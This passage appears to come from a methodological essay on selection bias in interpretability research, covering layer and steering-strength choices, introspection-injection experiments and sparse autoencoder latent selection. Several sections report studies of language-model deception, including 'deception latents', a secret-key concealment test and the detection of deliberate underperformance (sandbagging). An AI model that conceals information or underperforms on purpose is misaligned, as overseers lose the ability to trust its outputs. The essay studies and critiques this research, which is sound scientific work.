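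Layer 17 of the small model is no better justified than layer 18. Layer 31 of the large model lies 67.4% of the way through that model. In the small model, layer 17 lies at 65.4% and layer 18 at 69.2%, so layer 18 is the slightly closer match. The choice also depends on numbering, because Hollowell counts layers from zero, and a team that counted from one and applied the same rule would have read a different layer.

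Registering layer 18 as the second layer obliged Hollowell to run and report it whatever the result at layer 17. Without that commitment, a researcher pleased with the rise at layer 17 would have had little reason to check layer 18, and a critic who checked it later would have been suspected of searching for a layer that made the rise disappear. Hollowell left the registered verdict on layer 17 unchanged and called the rise a lead rather than a finding. That caution seems right, since the base models' rise was also smaller with two broader sets of human ratings, at .059 and .077, even at layer 17.

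For future work, Hollowell proposes measuring arousal over a band of layers. However, a single layer can distort the result for a whole band, as happened elsewhere in the same study. One measure averaged how well seven layers in the second half of each model agreed on the arrangement of the emotions. The 27B base model scored .949, the other five scored between .992 and .993, and two comparisons involving the 27B base model exceeded their floors. Its last layer caused the whole gap. Without that layer, the model scored .994, the difference in one of the two comparisons vanished, and the difference in the other changed sign. Hollowell therefore recommends repeating any analysis of a band with each layer left out in turn.

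### A peak beside a single value

Van der Ben and colleagues set their peak valence correlations of .76 and .83 beside Claude's .81, which came from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through. They also published the value at every layer, so it is possible to see what other ways of choosing would have produced:

| Model | Model that wrote the stories | Highest correlation | Two-thirds of the way through | At the layer that was best on the other stories |
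|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | .72 (layer 23) | .69 (layer 21) | .59 (layer 31) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | .76 (layer 31) | .57 (layer 21) | .75 (layer 23) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | .79 (layer 13) | .02 (layer 28) | .75 (layer 16) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | .83 (layer 16) | .10 (layer 28) | .80 (layer 13) |

The peak correlations are too high for selection alone to explain, so they do show that at some layer in each model, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors lines up with how pleasant the emotions are. The arousal results are less secure. The peak of .21 on the stories that Apertus wrote is barely above the average peak of about .19 expected from scanning 40 independent layers with no true relation. Real layers are not independent, so the expected peak is somewhat lower, but .21 is still weak evidence.

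The comparison cannot show which model tracks valence most closely, because the human ratings and the number of stories behind each vector differed. A scan of Claude's layers could also have raised its correlation of .81, but not lowered it. Similar peak correlations do not mean that the models are organised alike. In Gemma-4-E4B, no layer from the 17th onward exceeds .21 on either set of stories, while in Apertus-8B the correlation is close to zero for the first half of the network and high near the end.

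As the two-thirds column shows, a team that committed to the layer used for Claude and looked at no other would have reported, probably wrongly, that the valence result fails in Gemma-4-E4B. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little from layer to layer in this model, and van der Ben and colleagues infer that the valence information survives even where the first component no longer tracks it. A team can keep the fixed layer as its main test and also publish the full curve across layers, so that readers can tell a missing effect from one that appears elsewhere.

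The last column works as a rough validation split. Choosing the layer on the Gemma stories and measuring the correlation on the Apertus stories lowers the reported peaks from .83 to .75 and from .76 to .59. Part of that drop comes from the stories, because the ones Gemma wrote yield clearer vectors in both models. Choosing on the Apertus stories and measuring on the Gemma stories raises the correlations slightly, from .72 to .75 and from .79 to .80. The split guards only against choosing a layer that happens to suit one set of stories, since both sets use the same emotion words and human ratings. To guard against choosing one that happens to suit the words, a team could also choose the layer on half of the words and report the correlation on the rest.

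### Searching a grid for introspection

Steering studies also require a choice of strength, and the most closely examined example is a test of introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can notice when a researcher changes their activations. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The model then read in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. The prompt ended with a question about whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before that question until the end of the answer.

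Lindsey injected concepts from a random list of 50 words at layers spread evenly through each model and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At low strengths the model usually did not detect the injection, and at high strengths it began to describe the concept as if it were real or produced garbled text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

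The 20% success rate comes from the best combination of layer and strength in a grid, so it is probably a little too high. Even without any selection, 10 successes in 50 trials are compatible with true rates from about 11% to 33%. Selection does not affect the false-alarm rate, because trials without an injection have no layer or strength to choose. Selection also cannot have created the effect, because a model that raises no false alarms in 100 trials would hardly ever report an injection and name the right word by luck.

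Later runs also suggest that the inflation is small. They had other purposes but partly serve as a confirmation set. Lindsey reworded the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was 18% in 50 trials. Lindsey also tested new lists of people, countries, verbs, and concrete and abstract nouns with the layer and strength already fixed. Opus 4.1 had some success with every list and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

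Papers that cite a result from the best layer and strength tend to leave out that condition. Lindsey wrote that the model succeeds about 20% of the time when the layer and strength are right. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up that Lindsey co-wrote, summarises the result as a rate of about 20% across diverse concepts and doesn't mention the layer or strength. A team that expects readers to quote one number could report the average over all the layers and strengths tested, or over a subset chosen in advance, along with the best result.

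### What counts as a success

Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge each answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and the model both claimed to notice an injected thought and correctly identified the concept or a closely related one. The model also had to claim detection before or while naming the concept. This last condition matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept whether or not it detects the injection. A model that has already written about amphitheatres for no reason could infer from its own words that something is wrong.

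The result can depend heavily on the scoring rule. When the model was given a simpler prompt and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. That is a substantial effect if every "yes" counts, but only 2 of the 50 answers (4%) suggested introspection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They recorded detection and identification separately and reported results for every layer instead of only the best. When results were averaged over steering strengths, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Correct identification was much rarer, at most 13.9% in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama. Neither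 model claimed to detect an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

These percentages leave out incoherent answers, while Lindsey counted those as failures. The difference can be large, since Lederman and Mahowald required only 5% of answers to be coherent. If 5% of a model's answers are coherent and it claims detection in half of those, its detection rate is 50% when incoherent answers are left out and 2.5% when they count as failures. Lederman and Mahowald also kept only strengths at which detection reached 25% at some layer, which excluded Llama's results at strengths 3 to 6. Llama's peak of 31.7% is therefore partly a product of this filter, although the filter is a sensible way to find a working strength and they show the excluded results in an appendix.

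Their judge was also lenient about identification and accepted any word from the same semantic neighbourhood. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The list of concepts includes "banana", "cherry" and "lemon", so a lenient judge could sometimes count the model's default answer as a success. The effect on the overall rate is small with 821 concepts, but it might not be with a short list. In a later experiment, the researchers searched for the exact word instead.

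Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They found that replacing the model's "Ok" in the prompt with the concept word raised correct identification in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by no more than 11.4. When they stopped steering before the model began its answer, detection barely changed, but at later layers the model named the concept much less often.

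### When "yes" is not a detection

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this with 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha et al., 2025) found the opposite in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The study tried eight layers and five strengths and measured how far an injection moved the model's preference from "no" towards "yes". At the earliest layer and the greatest strength, the model appeared to detect 97.3% of injections, where 50% is chance. But the same injection moved the preference just as far on factual questions (3.22 units) as on the detection question (3.19 units). Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at .999, and the average difference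 between them was −0.01. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same confound in the same model.

The 97.3% was not due to chance, so running more trials would not have lowered it. A team that searches a grid for the most "yes" answers will find the cell where the injection distorts the answers most, whether or not the model detects anything. It would do better to choose the cell by the difference in "yes" rates between the detection question and the control question, and then confirm that difference on new trials.

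A control question can also be too easy. Lederman and Mahowald found little bias in their large models when they asked factual questions directly. Only 0.4% of Qwen's answers affirmed that humans can breathe underwater. They then gave false claims the same framing as the introspection test, including the statement that an intervention would take place on half of the trials. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen answered 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and 16.3% of its coherent answers affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates at the layers they tested were still higher, but by much less than the factual questions alone would suggest.

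In the control that is hardest to interpret, Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered model whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At some early layers it answered yes much more often about itself, and in a first version of their paper they took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it rarely answered yes at the early layers either. With a shorter question about another model, part of the gap returned. They say in an appendix that they are now less confident in direct access. They had also used the gap to choose the layers for two further experiments, so prompt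 length may have influenced that choice.

Hahami and colleagues also designed tests that a model cannot pass just by tending to answer "yes". They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, it was right up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). These are the best results from 77 and 60 cells respectively, but each cell rests on hundreds of predictions, so picking the best one inflates the accuracy only slightly. The model succeeded only when the vector was injected in the early layers, whereas Claude detected injections best about two-thirds of the way through its layers, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing. The model might also pick the injected sentence because it stands out, without representing anything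 about its own state.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what these detections mean. In Lindsey's design, altering the activations also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that detects only unusual states would get the same score as one that detects interventions. Singh's team added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often labelled these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The team also re-examined a test in which models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success on that test does not require access to internal states.

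The disagreement is partly about the threshold for calling a result introspection. Lindsey names anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and allows that a model may be aware only that a thought is unusual in context. Lederman and Mahowald count detecting an anomaly with unknown content as introspection, and compare it to a well-known account of how people explain their own behaviour. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own state as a state, and point out that a simple alarm triggered by overly large activations could report interventions reliably without doing so. By their standard no success rate would be high enough, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. A team that wants to claim introspection should state before the test which meaning it intends, since the same data support the claim under one meaning and not another.

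The headline rates look very different once their success rules are beside them:

| Model | What counted as a success | Highest rate | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Coherent answer that claims detection and names the concept, out of all trials | About 20% | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | Claim of detection, out of coherent answers | 53.9% | About as many claims about another model at many layers |
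| Llama 3.1 8B | Shift towards "yes" after an injection | 97.3% | Equal shift on factual questions |

The smallest number belongs to the strictest rule, and the largest one carries no evidence of introspection.

False alarms can also undermine a result. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was right about injections 75.2% of the time with a plain prompt. When the prompt included a document favourable to the idea of introspection, accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because the false alarm rate rose to 97%. Reporting only how many injections the model detected would have hidden this drop.

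### Fixing the strength in advance

A plan that gives only "strength 5" is ambiguous, because strength has no common unit. Hahami and colleagues rescaled every vector to a length of 1 before multiplying it by the strength, while Lederman and Mahowald multiplied each vector without rescaling it. The strength used can also differ between models. *Latent Introspection* used 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for Qwen2.5 72B, although the two models are similar in size and have the same number of layers.

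A team can preregister a dose rule, a procedure for choosing the steering strength without looking at the outcome of interest. The team could inject the vector at rising strengths while the model answers questions unrelated to the construct, such as requests for recipes. A judge who doesn't know the strength would rate whether each answer is coherent. The team would then use the highest strength at which, say, 95% of the answers remain coherent. It would find this strength once per model and use it for every concept.

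The last condition rules out choosing a separate strength for each concept, because that would give every concept several chances of a spurious success. Researchers could otherwise justify the choice by citing Lindsey's finding that the strength at which the model notices an injection varies by concept.

Control vectors need to have the same length as the concept vector after scaling, not just the same multiplier. Lindsey matched random vectors to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, and the model still reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. At smaller lengths it reported none. If Lindsey had tested random vectors only at those smaller lengths, the model would have seemed to detect only meaningful concepts.

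A dose rule can give a poor steering strength, just as a fixed layer can be a poor choice. The highest strength that keeps the text coherent may be too weak for an effect that appears only near the point where the text breaks down. Llama 3.1 405B had a narrow usable range, with little detection at strengths 3 to 6 and almost no coherent answers at strength 11 in the later layers. The team can plan for this by also running half and double the chosen strength and reporting all three results, with the chosen strength as the main test.

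The plan should specify the success rule in equal detail. For the introspection test, a team could count incoherent answers as failures. It could also require the detection rate to be at least 10 percentage points above the highest "yes" rate on any identically framed control question in the same cell. Qwen would fail to meet this rule at many layers, because it claimed injections in another model about as often as in itself.

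## Selecting latents from a sparse autoencoder

A team using a sparse autoencoder must also choose which latents to study. An autoencoder for a single layer often has 32,000 latents, so this search covers many more candidates than a grid of layers and strengths.

### What chance produces among 32,000 latents

Suppose a team rates 100 texts for fear and correlates the ratings with the activation of each latent. If none of the 32,000 latents is related to fear, about 1,600 of the correlations will still be significant at the 5% level. The correlations will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about .1, and the latent with the strongest correlation will reach around .4. Many of the team's texts that activate this latent most will be frightening, so "fear" will seem a reasonable name for it.

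The highest correlation expected by chance depends more on the number of texts than on the number of latents searched. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) used one autoencoder for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, about a million latents in total. With 100 texts, searching all the layers instead of one would raise the highest chance correlation only from about .4 to .48. Using 500 texts would cut it to about .19 for a single layer.

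The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. The team chooses the rate it will tolerate, *q*, then ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with *q* × *k*/32,000. It selects the last latent whose *p*-value is at or below its threshold, along with every latent ranked before it.

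| Rule | *p*-value needed | Correlation needed with 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | .05 | .20 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, if 100 latents pass | .0003 | .35 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | .0000016 | .46 |

Strict significance thresholds miss real associations when there are few texts. A latent with a true correlation of .3 would pass a Bonferroni-corrected threshold about 3% of the time with 100 texts and about 98% of the time with 500.

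All these figures are approximate, because latents are inactive on most texts. If 50 of the 100 texts are frightening and a latent is equally active on just five texts, all of them frightening, the usual test for a correlation gives *p* = .02. But five texts picked at random would be all frightening or all non-frightening 5.6% of the time, so an exact test gives *p* = .056. Latents also overlap, so false positives tend to cluster, as they do across neighbouring layers. A team can estimate the effect of both problems on its own data by repeating the selection with shuffled labels.

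### Selecting and measuring on the same data

A correction helps a team decide whether an association exists, but the measured size can still be too large, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. With 100 texts, a latent whose true correlation is .3 can pass Bonferroni only if its measured correlation reaches .46. On 100 fresh texts, the same latent will average .3. The best of 32,000 unrelated latents will drop from about .4 to an average of zero.

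Neuroscientists ran into the problem with brain scans, which measure activity in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) described studies that selected voxels for showing an effect and then measured the effect in the same data. It found at least one such analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul et al., 2009) examined reported correlations above .8 between brain activity and personality, and estimated that the limited reliability of both measures should cap them at about .74. Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles, and more than half acknowledged averaging correlations over only those voxels that had passed a threshold. Critics replied that many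 of the studies had corrected for multiple tests, so the effects could be real even if the published sizes were too large. Both sides can be right, because correcting for multiple tests limits false positives, but an unbiased estimate of an effect's size still requires fresh data.

Selection by steering can be circular too. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. The researchers gave a model a secret key and counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the key. They then raised or lowered a latent by five times its original activation and recorded the latent as a deception latent if the answer flipped. This produced 112 deception latents.

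A latent joined the list if it flipped a single answer, and a strong intervention can do that simply by disrupting the model. A latent that flips answers by accident in 3% of cases would have a 46% chance of joining the list after 20 prompts. As a control, the researchers compared the ten latents that occurred most often with random groups of ten others from the same list. Those others had also flipped an answer, so the comparison cannot show that the latents on the list differ from ordinary ones.

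### Deception latents and claims of consciousness

A team can choose latents by their labels instead of running a statistical search. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, did this to investigate why language models sometimes claim to be conscious. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. With the three control prompts, six of the models almost never did, but Claude 4 Opus reported one in every trial when asked the question with no preparation.

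The researchers then tested whether such reports were role-play. They switched to Llama 3.3 70B, for which the company Goodfire had trained an autoencoder and labelled its latents. They picked latents with labels about deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the self-referential prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious, and varied one latent at a time from −0.6 (suppression) to +0.6 (amplification), with ten runs at each setting. For each of the six latents they show results for, the model nearly always claimed consciousness under suppression and did so far less under amplification.

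In a second version, Berg and colleagues drew two to four latents at random from their set for each trial and suppressed or amplified them together. The model claimed consciousness in 96% of the 50 suppression trials and 16% of the 50 amplification trials. They argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying role-play latents should have produced more claims. They suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

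On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the truthfulness score was .44 under suppression and .20 under amplification, and it was higher under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. After the three control prompts, the model never claimed an experience under either suppression or amplification, so suppression doesn't make the model claim consciousness in every context.

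The gap between 96% and 16% (*p* < 10⁻¹⁵) is much too large to be an accident of sampling, but the *p*-value doesn't account for the choice of latents, just as Hollowell's didn't account for the choice of layer. Berg and colleagues give no rule for choosing the set beyond the theme of the labels, and report no tests of random latents, latents with unrelated labels or latents selected by their activity on deceptive text. The random draws in the second version came only from the deception and role-play set. A random-latent control would have been feasible, since *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* set out to compare deception latents with random ones in the same Goodfire autoencoder to detect models that deliberately underperform.

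Without that comparison, the smooth response to rising strength is weak evidence about deception. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered latents selected for their link to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, and random latents that were active on the same questions. The effect grew at each increase in strength for 51.8% of the selected cases and 46.6% of the random ones. Berg and colleagues have stronger evidence in one respect, because all six latents they show moved the answers in the same direction.

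The TruthfulQA results give some support to the labels. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* explains that checking a "deception" latent on deceptive text is circular if researchers defined the latent by the text that activates it, and proposes testing whether steering with it increases deceptive output. The TruthfulQA comparison comes close to such a test, but it lacks a score for the unsteered model, so it doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification damaged it. The judge also had to classify every answer as truthful or deceptive, so answers that were merely confused could have counted as deceptive.

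Amplification may also have had its effect by changing the topic of the text. The amplified model called its words "a fabrication of awareness" and itself a machine built to maintain an illusion. If these latents make a model write about fakery, a denial of consciousness would follow naturally, whether or not the model represents the denial as false.

Another explanation is that suppression weakened the model's training to deny being conscious. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an analogous result, in which removing a direction associated with refusals made models report injected thoughts more often. Berg and colleagues tested a general version of this idea with requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. They found no systematic effect, although some average ratings differed. On a five-point scale, toxicity averaged 1.00 under suppression and 2.05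 under amplification, and political bias averaged 1.35 and 1.90. These differences count against a general loosening of training, which predicts higher ratings under suppression. Suppression could still have weakened only the trained disclaimers about consciousness. Berg and colleagues leave this possibility open and say that settling it will require models without such training. They also accept that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play, in which case role-play latents would not detect it.

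The experiment therefore shows that some latents with these labels strongly affect what Llama says about its consciousness. To connect the effect with honesty, a replication would need an unsteered baseline and random latents that change the activations by the same amount. It would also need a control question with a known answer, such as whether the model has hands, after the same self-referential prompt.

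### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

For teams that do search statistically, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a method that compares each latent with an artificial double, called a knockoff. The demonstration concerned positive and negative film reviews and went as follows:

1. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents at one layer.
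2. For each latent, a program generated a knockoff with the same pattern of correlations with the other latents. The program did not use the labels, so a knockoff carries no information about them beyond what the real latents carry.
3. A single regression predicted the labels from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that shrinks unhelpful weights to zero.
4. Each latent received the score *W* = |β| − |β̃|, where β is its weight and β̃ the weight of its knockoff.
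5. Enkhbayar selected latents with *W* at or above τ, the lowest threshold at which (1 + number with *W* ≤ −τ) / (number with *W* ≥ τ) is no more than .1.

A latent that gives the regression no information about the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. The threshold was .158, and 129 latents passed, which means that at most 11 latents scored −.158 or lower.

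The method guarantees that false discoveries will make up at most 10% of the selected latents on average over many repetitions. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that are statistically interchangeable with the original latents. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but real latents are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. It is unclear how much this mismatch raises the true rate of false discoveries.

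Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents are noise, but the method limits false discoveries and does not measure how many real associations it misses. Enkhbayar interprets the five latents with the most negative scores as misleading, although the procedure treats such scores as chance. As evidence that the selection worked, Enkhbayar reports that the scores of selected latents were 5.4 times as large as those of rejected ones. This is circular, because sorting pure noise by score would also put the larger scores in the selected group. Accuracy on new sentences would be a better check than the reported 77.4%, which comes from the sentences used to fit the regression.

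The first step may be the most likely to miss rare emotional states. It kept only the most active latents, which made the calculation manageable but discarded the other 98%. A latent for panic or grief could easily be among those discarded.

### Selecting by activity or by effect

Like a probe, a latent may pick up information that the network never uses. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but the later layers use only the second. Both predict the output equally well, but changing the first has no effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this example and proves a more general result. Ordinary texts move a network's activations in only some directions. If an intervention moves them in another direction, no statistic based on those texts alone can determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

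Researchers who have access to the network can instead calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the planned change and average the result over texts. They call this average the attribution, E[Δ(*H*)ᵀ∇*F*(*H*)], where *H* is the activations, Δ the planned change and *F* the output. When they removed single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had an effect. A probe predicted it correctly in only 17% to 35%, mostly because the probe read only the last token, where many of the latents were never active.

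They then compared six rules for choosing up to ten latents. For each rule they removed the chosen latents on prompts they had not used for selection and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average size of the effect in standard deviations:

| Rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | .47 | .51 | 2.17 | .31 |
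| Importance score that allows for overlap between latents | .18 | .72 | .79 | .10 |
| Difference in mean activation | .14 | .52 | .37 | .07 |
| Correlation | .07 | .14 | .13 | .13 |
| Rank test | .05 | .24 | .12 | .03 |
| Probe coefficient | .01 | .01 | .03 | under .01 |

Attribution beat correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. The 95% interval for its advantage over the importance score included zero. The interval for its advantage over differences in mean activation, a common way to find latents for a construct, excluded zero, but not after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons. Guo and colleagues disclose that they designed this comparison after seeing their other aggregate results but before running it.

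The ranking partly reflects what each rule is for, since attribution selects for the same effect that the test measures. Testing on fresh prompts guards against a lucky selection, but a larger effect is not always a better one. Attribution is also a local approximation. At small steering strengths, it identified the latent with the largest steering effect in all 28 shortlists. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times each latent's maximum activation, it did so in only 5 of the 28, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

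The tasks involved facts, words and arithmetic, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to psychological constructs. A team would first have to express the construct as a number that the network outputs. For claims of consciousness, this could be the log-probability of "yes" minus the same figure for a control question, to offset any general bias towards "yes". Correlation and differences in means can still help find latents that might represent fear, but a claim that a latent influences frightened behaviour needs evidence from an intervention.

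### Which autoencoder

Researchers can have different latents to choose from even when two autoencoders are trained on the same activations, because training starts from random weights set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least .7 with those of its counterpart. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia autoencoders with different seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

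Latents with no counterpart in another training run can still be easy to interpret. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same latent. Agreement across layers can also mislead, because Google DeepMind used a single seed for all the autoencoders in its widely used Gemma Scope collection.

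Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Position*, finding an average similarity of about .80 between runs of TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose had found this type less stable than older designs. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since Song, Muhamed and colleagues reported average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose reported the share of latents above a cut-off. Autoencoder size may also matter, as Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger autoencoders. They also found more overlap after longer training.

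Measured agreement between sparse autoencoders can depend heavily on the matching standard. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave 67% agreement with the reference when a latent's detecting and writing weights only had to match the same counterpart, but 2% under Paulo and Belrose's stricter standard. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. The autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible latents.

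Ghosh and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues that partly reconciles these findings. It found that latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small groups of directions that reappear across runs. Different runs may divide the same part of activation space in different ways. If so, claims about a group of related latents will hold after retraining more often than claims about a single latent.

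A team that reports a fear latent should therefore look for it in at least one autoencoder trained from another seed, using a matching rule fixed in advance. For the deception latents, this would mean training a new autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. Even an exact rerun has become harder, because Berg and colleagues used Goodfire's API, which Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* lists as deprecated since February 2026.

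### How many latents to change together

After ranking its latents, a team must choose how many to change, whether one, ten or two hundred. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used a search to choose this number. For each of the Big Five personality traits, they varied how many trait-raising and trait-lowering latents to change, and how strongly. With five values for each of the four settings, the first stage alone covered 625 combinations per trait. They scored each combination by how closely the output resembled reference texts for the trait, with a penalty for lost performance on a general knowledge test.

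The best setting for Extraversion used nine trait-raising latents and the best for Openness used 25, which Courtis and Hu suggest is because the model encodes Extraversion more compactly. But 25 was the upper end of the initial range, so the search may have stopped before reaching the best number. The score also worked badly for Openness, because text steered away from the trait resembled the reference texts more than text steered towards it. Neither number is strong evidence of how the model organises personality unless a repeated search on new outputs finds similar numbers.

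Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, obtained different results from a single latent and a set of 200. The study looked for latents in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. The best single latent distinguished them fairly well, with an AUC of .81, but steering with it did not improve the model's judgement about when to decline a question. Removing 200 latents, about 0.3% of the total, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of removing random sets of 200. A paper that reported only one of these tests could have concluded that the latents do nothing or that they control when the model declines, depending on the test. But one test steered a latent and the other removed latents, so comparing them cannot show that 200 were necessary.

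The larger effect turned out to be confabulation. When another model checked the answers about things Qwen was supposed to know, removing the latents had raised wrong answers from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero. The comparison with random sets had ruled out the possibility that removing any 200 latents would have the same effect, but identifying the effect required reading the answers.

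A team can limit its freedom to choose how many latents to select by naming a few set sizes in advance, such as 1, 10 and 100, and reporting results for all of them with the same type of intervention. Random latents used for comparison should be about as active on the test prompts as the selected ones, because removing inactive latents changes nothing and makes any selected set look special.

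## Running every defensible analysis to see whether the finding holds

A team can check several layers, then several sets of latents, and still not notice that its finding depends on one particular combination of the two. In a multiverse analysis, which psychologists proposed in 2016, researchers run every defensible combination of choices, each called a specification, and report all the results.

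### How to build a specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed a widely used three-step version of the method in *Specification Curve* (2015). The researcher first lists every decision between the hypothesis and the result, lists the reasonable options for each, and combines them in every possible way. An option is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another option. The researcher then runs all the resulting specifications and plots the results as a curve from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. Finally, the researcher tests whether the whole curve could have arisen with no real effect.

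The main example in *Specification curve analysis* (2020) is a 2014 study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. The paper identifies five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and which type of regression to run, that together give 1,728 specifications. Its supplement justifies the options one by one, often from published practice. For instance, some statisticians discourage regressions on the logarithm of deaths, but the analysis includes one, partly because a well-cited paper on natural disasters had done so.

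Of the 1,728 specifications, 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. Simonsohn and colleagues estimated what chance would produce by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and rerunning every specification on 500 shuffled datasets. In 425 of them, at least 37 specifications were significant. The near-unanimous direction was also consistent with chance (*p* = .156), because specifications that use the same data tend to agree.

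They also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers applied for jobs with made-up résumés. All 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for applicants with distinctively Black names, and 85 were significant, a count that shuffled data almost never matched. The evidence was weaker for a second claim that these applicants gained less from a better résumé. The effect was in the predicted direction in 79 specifications but significant in only 13.

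### A multiverse of circuits in GPT-2 small

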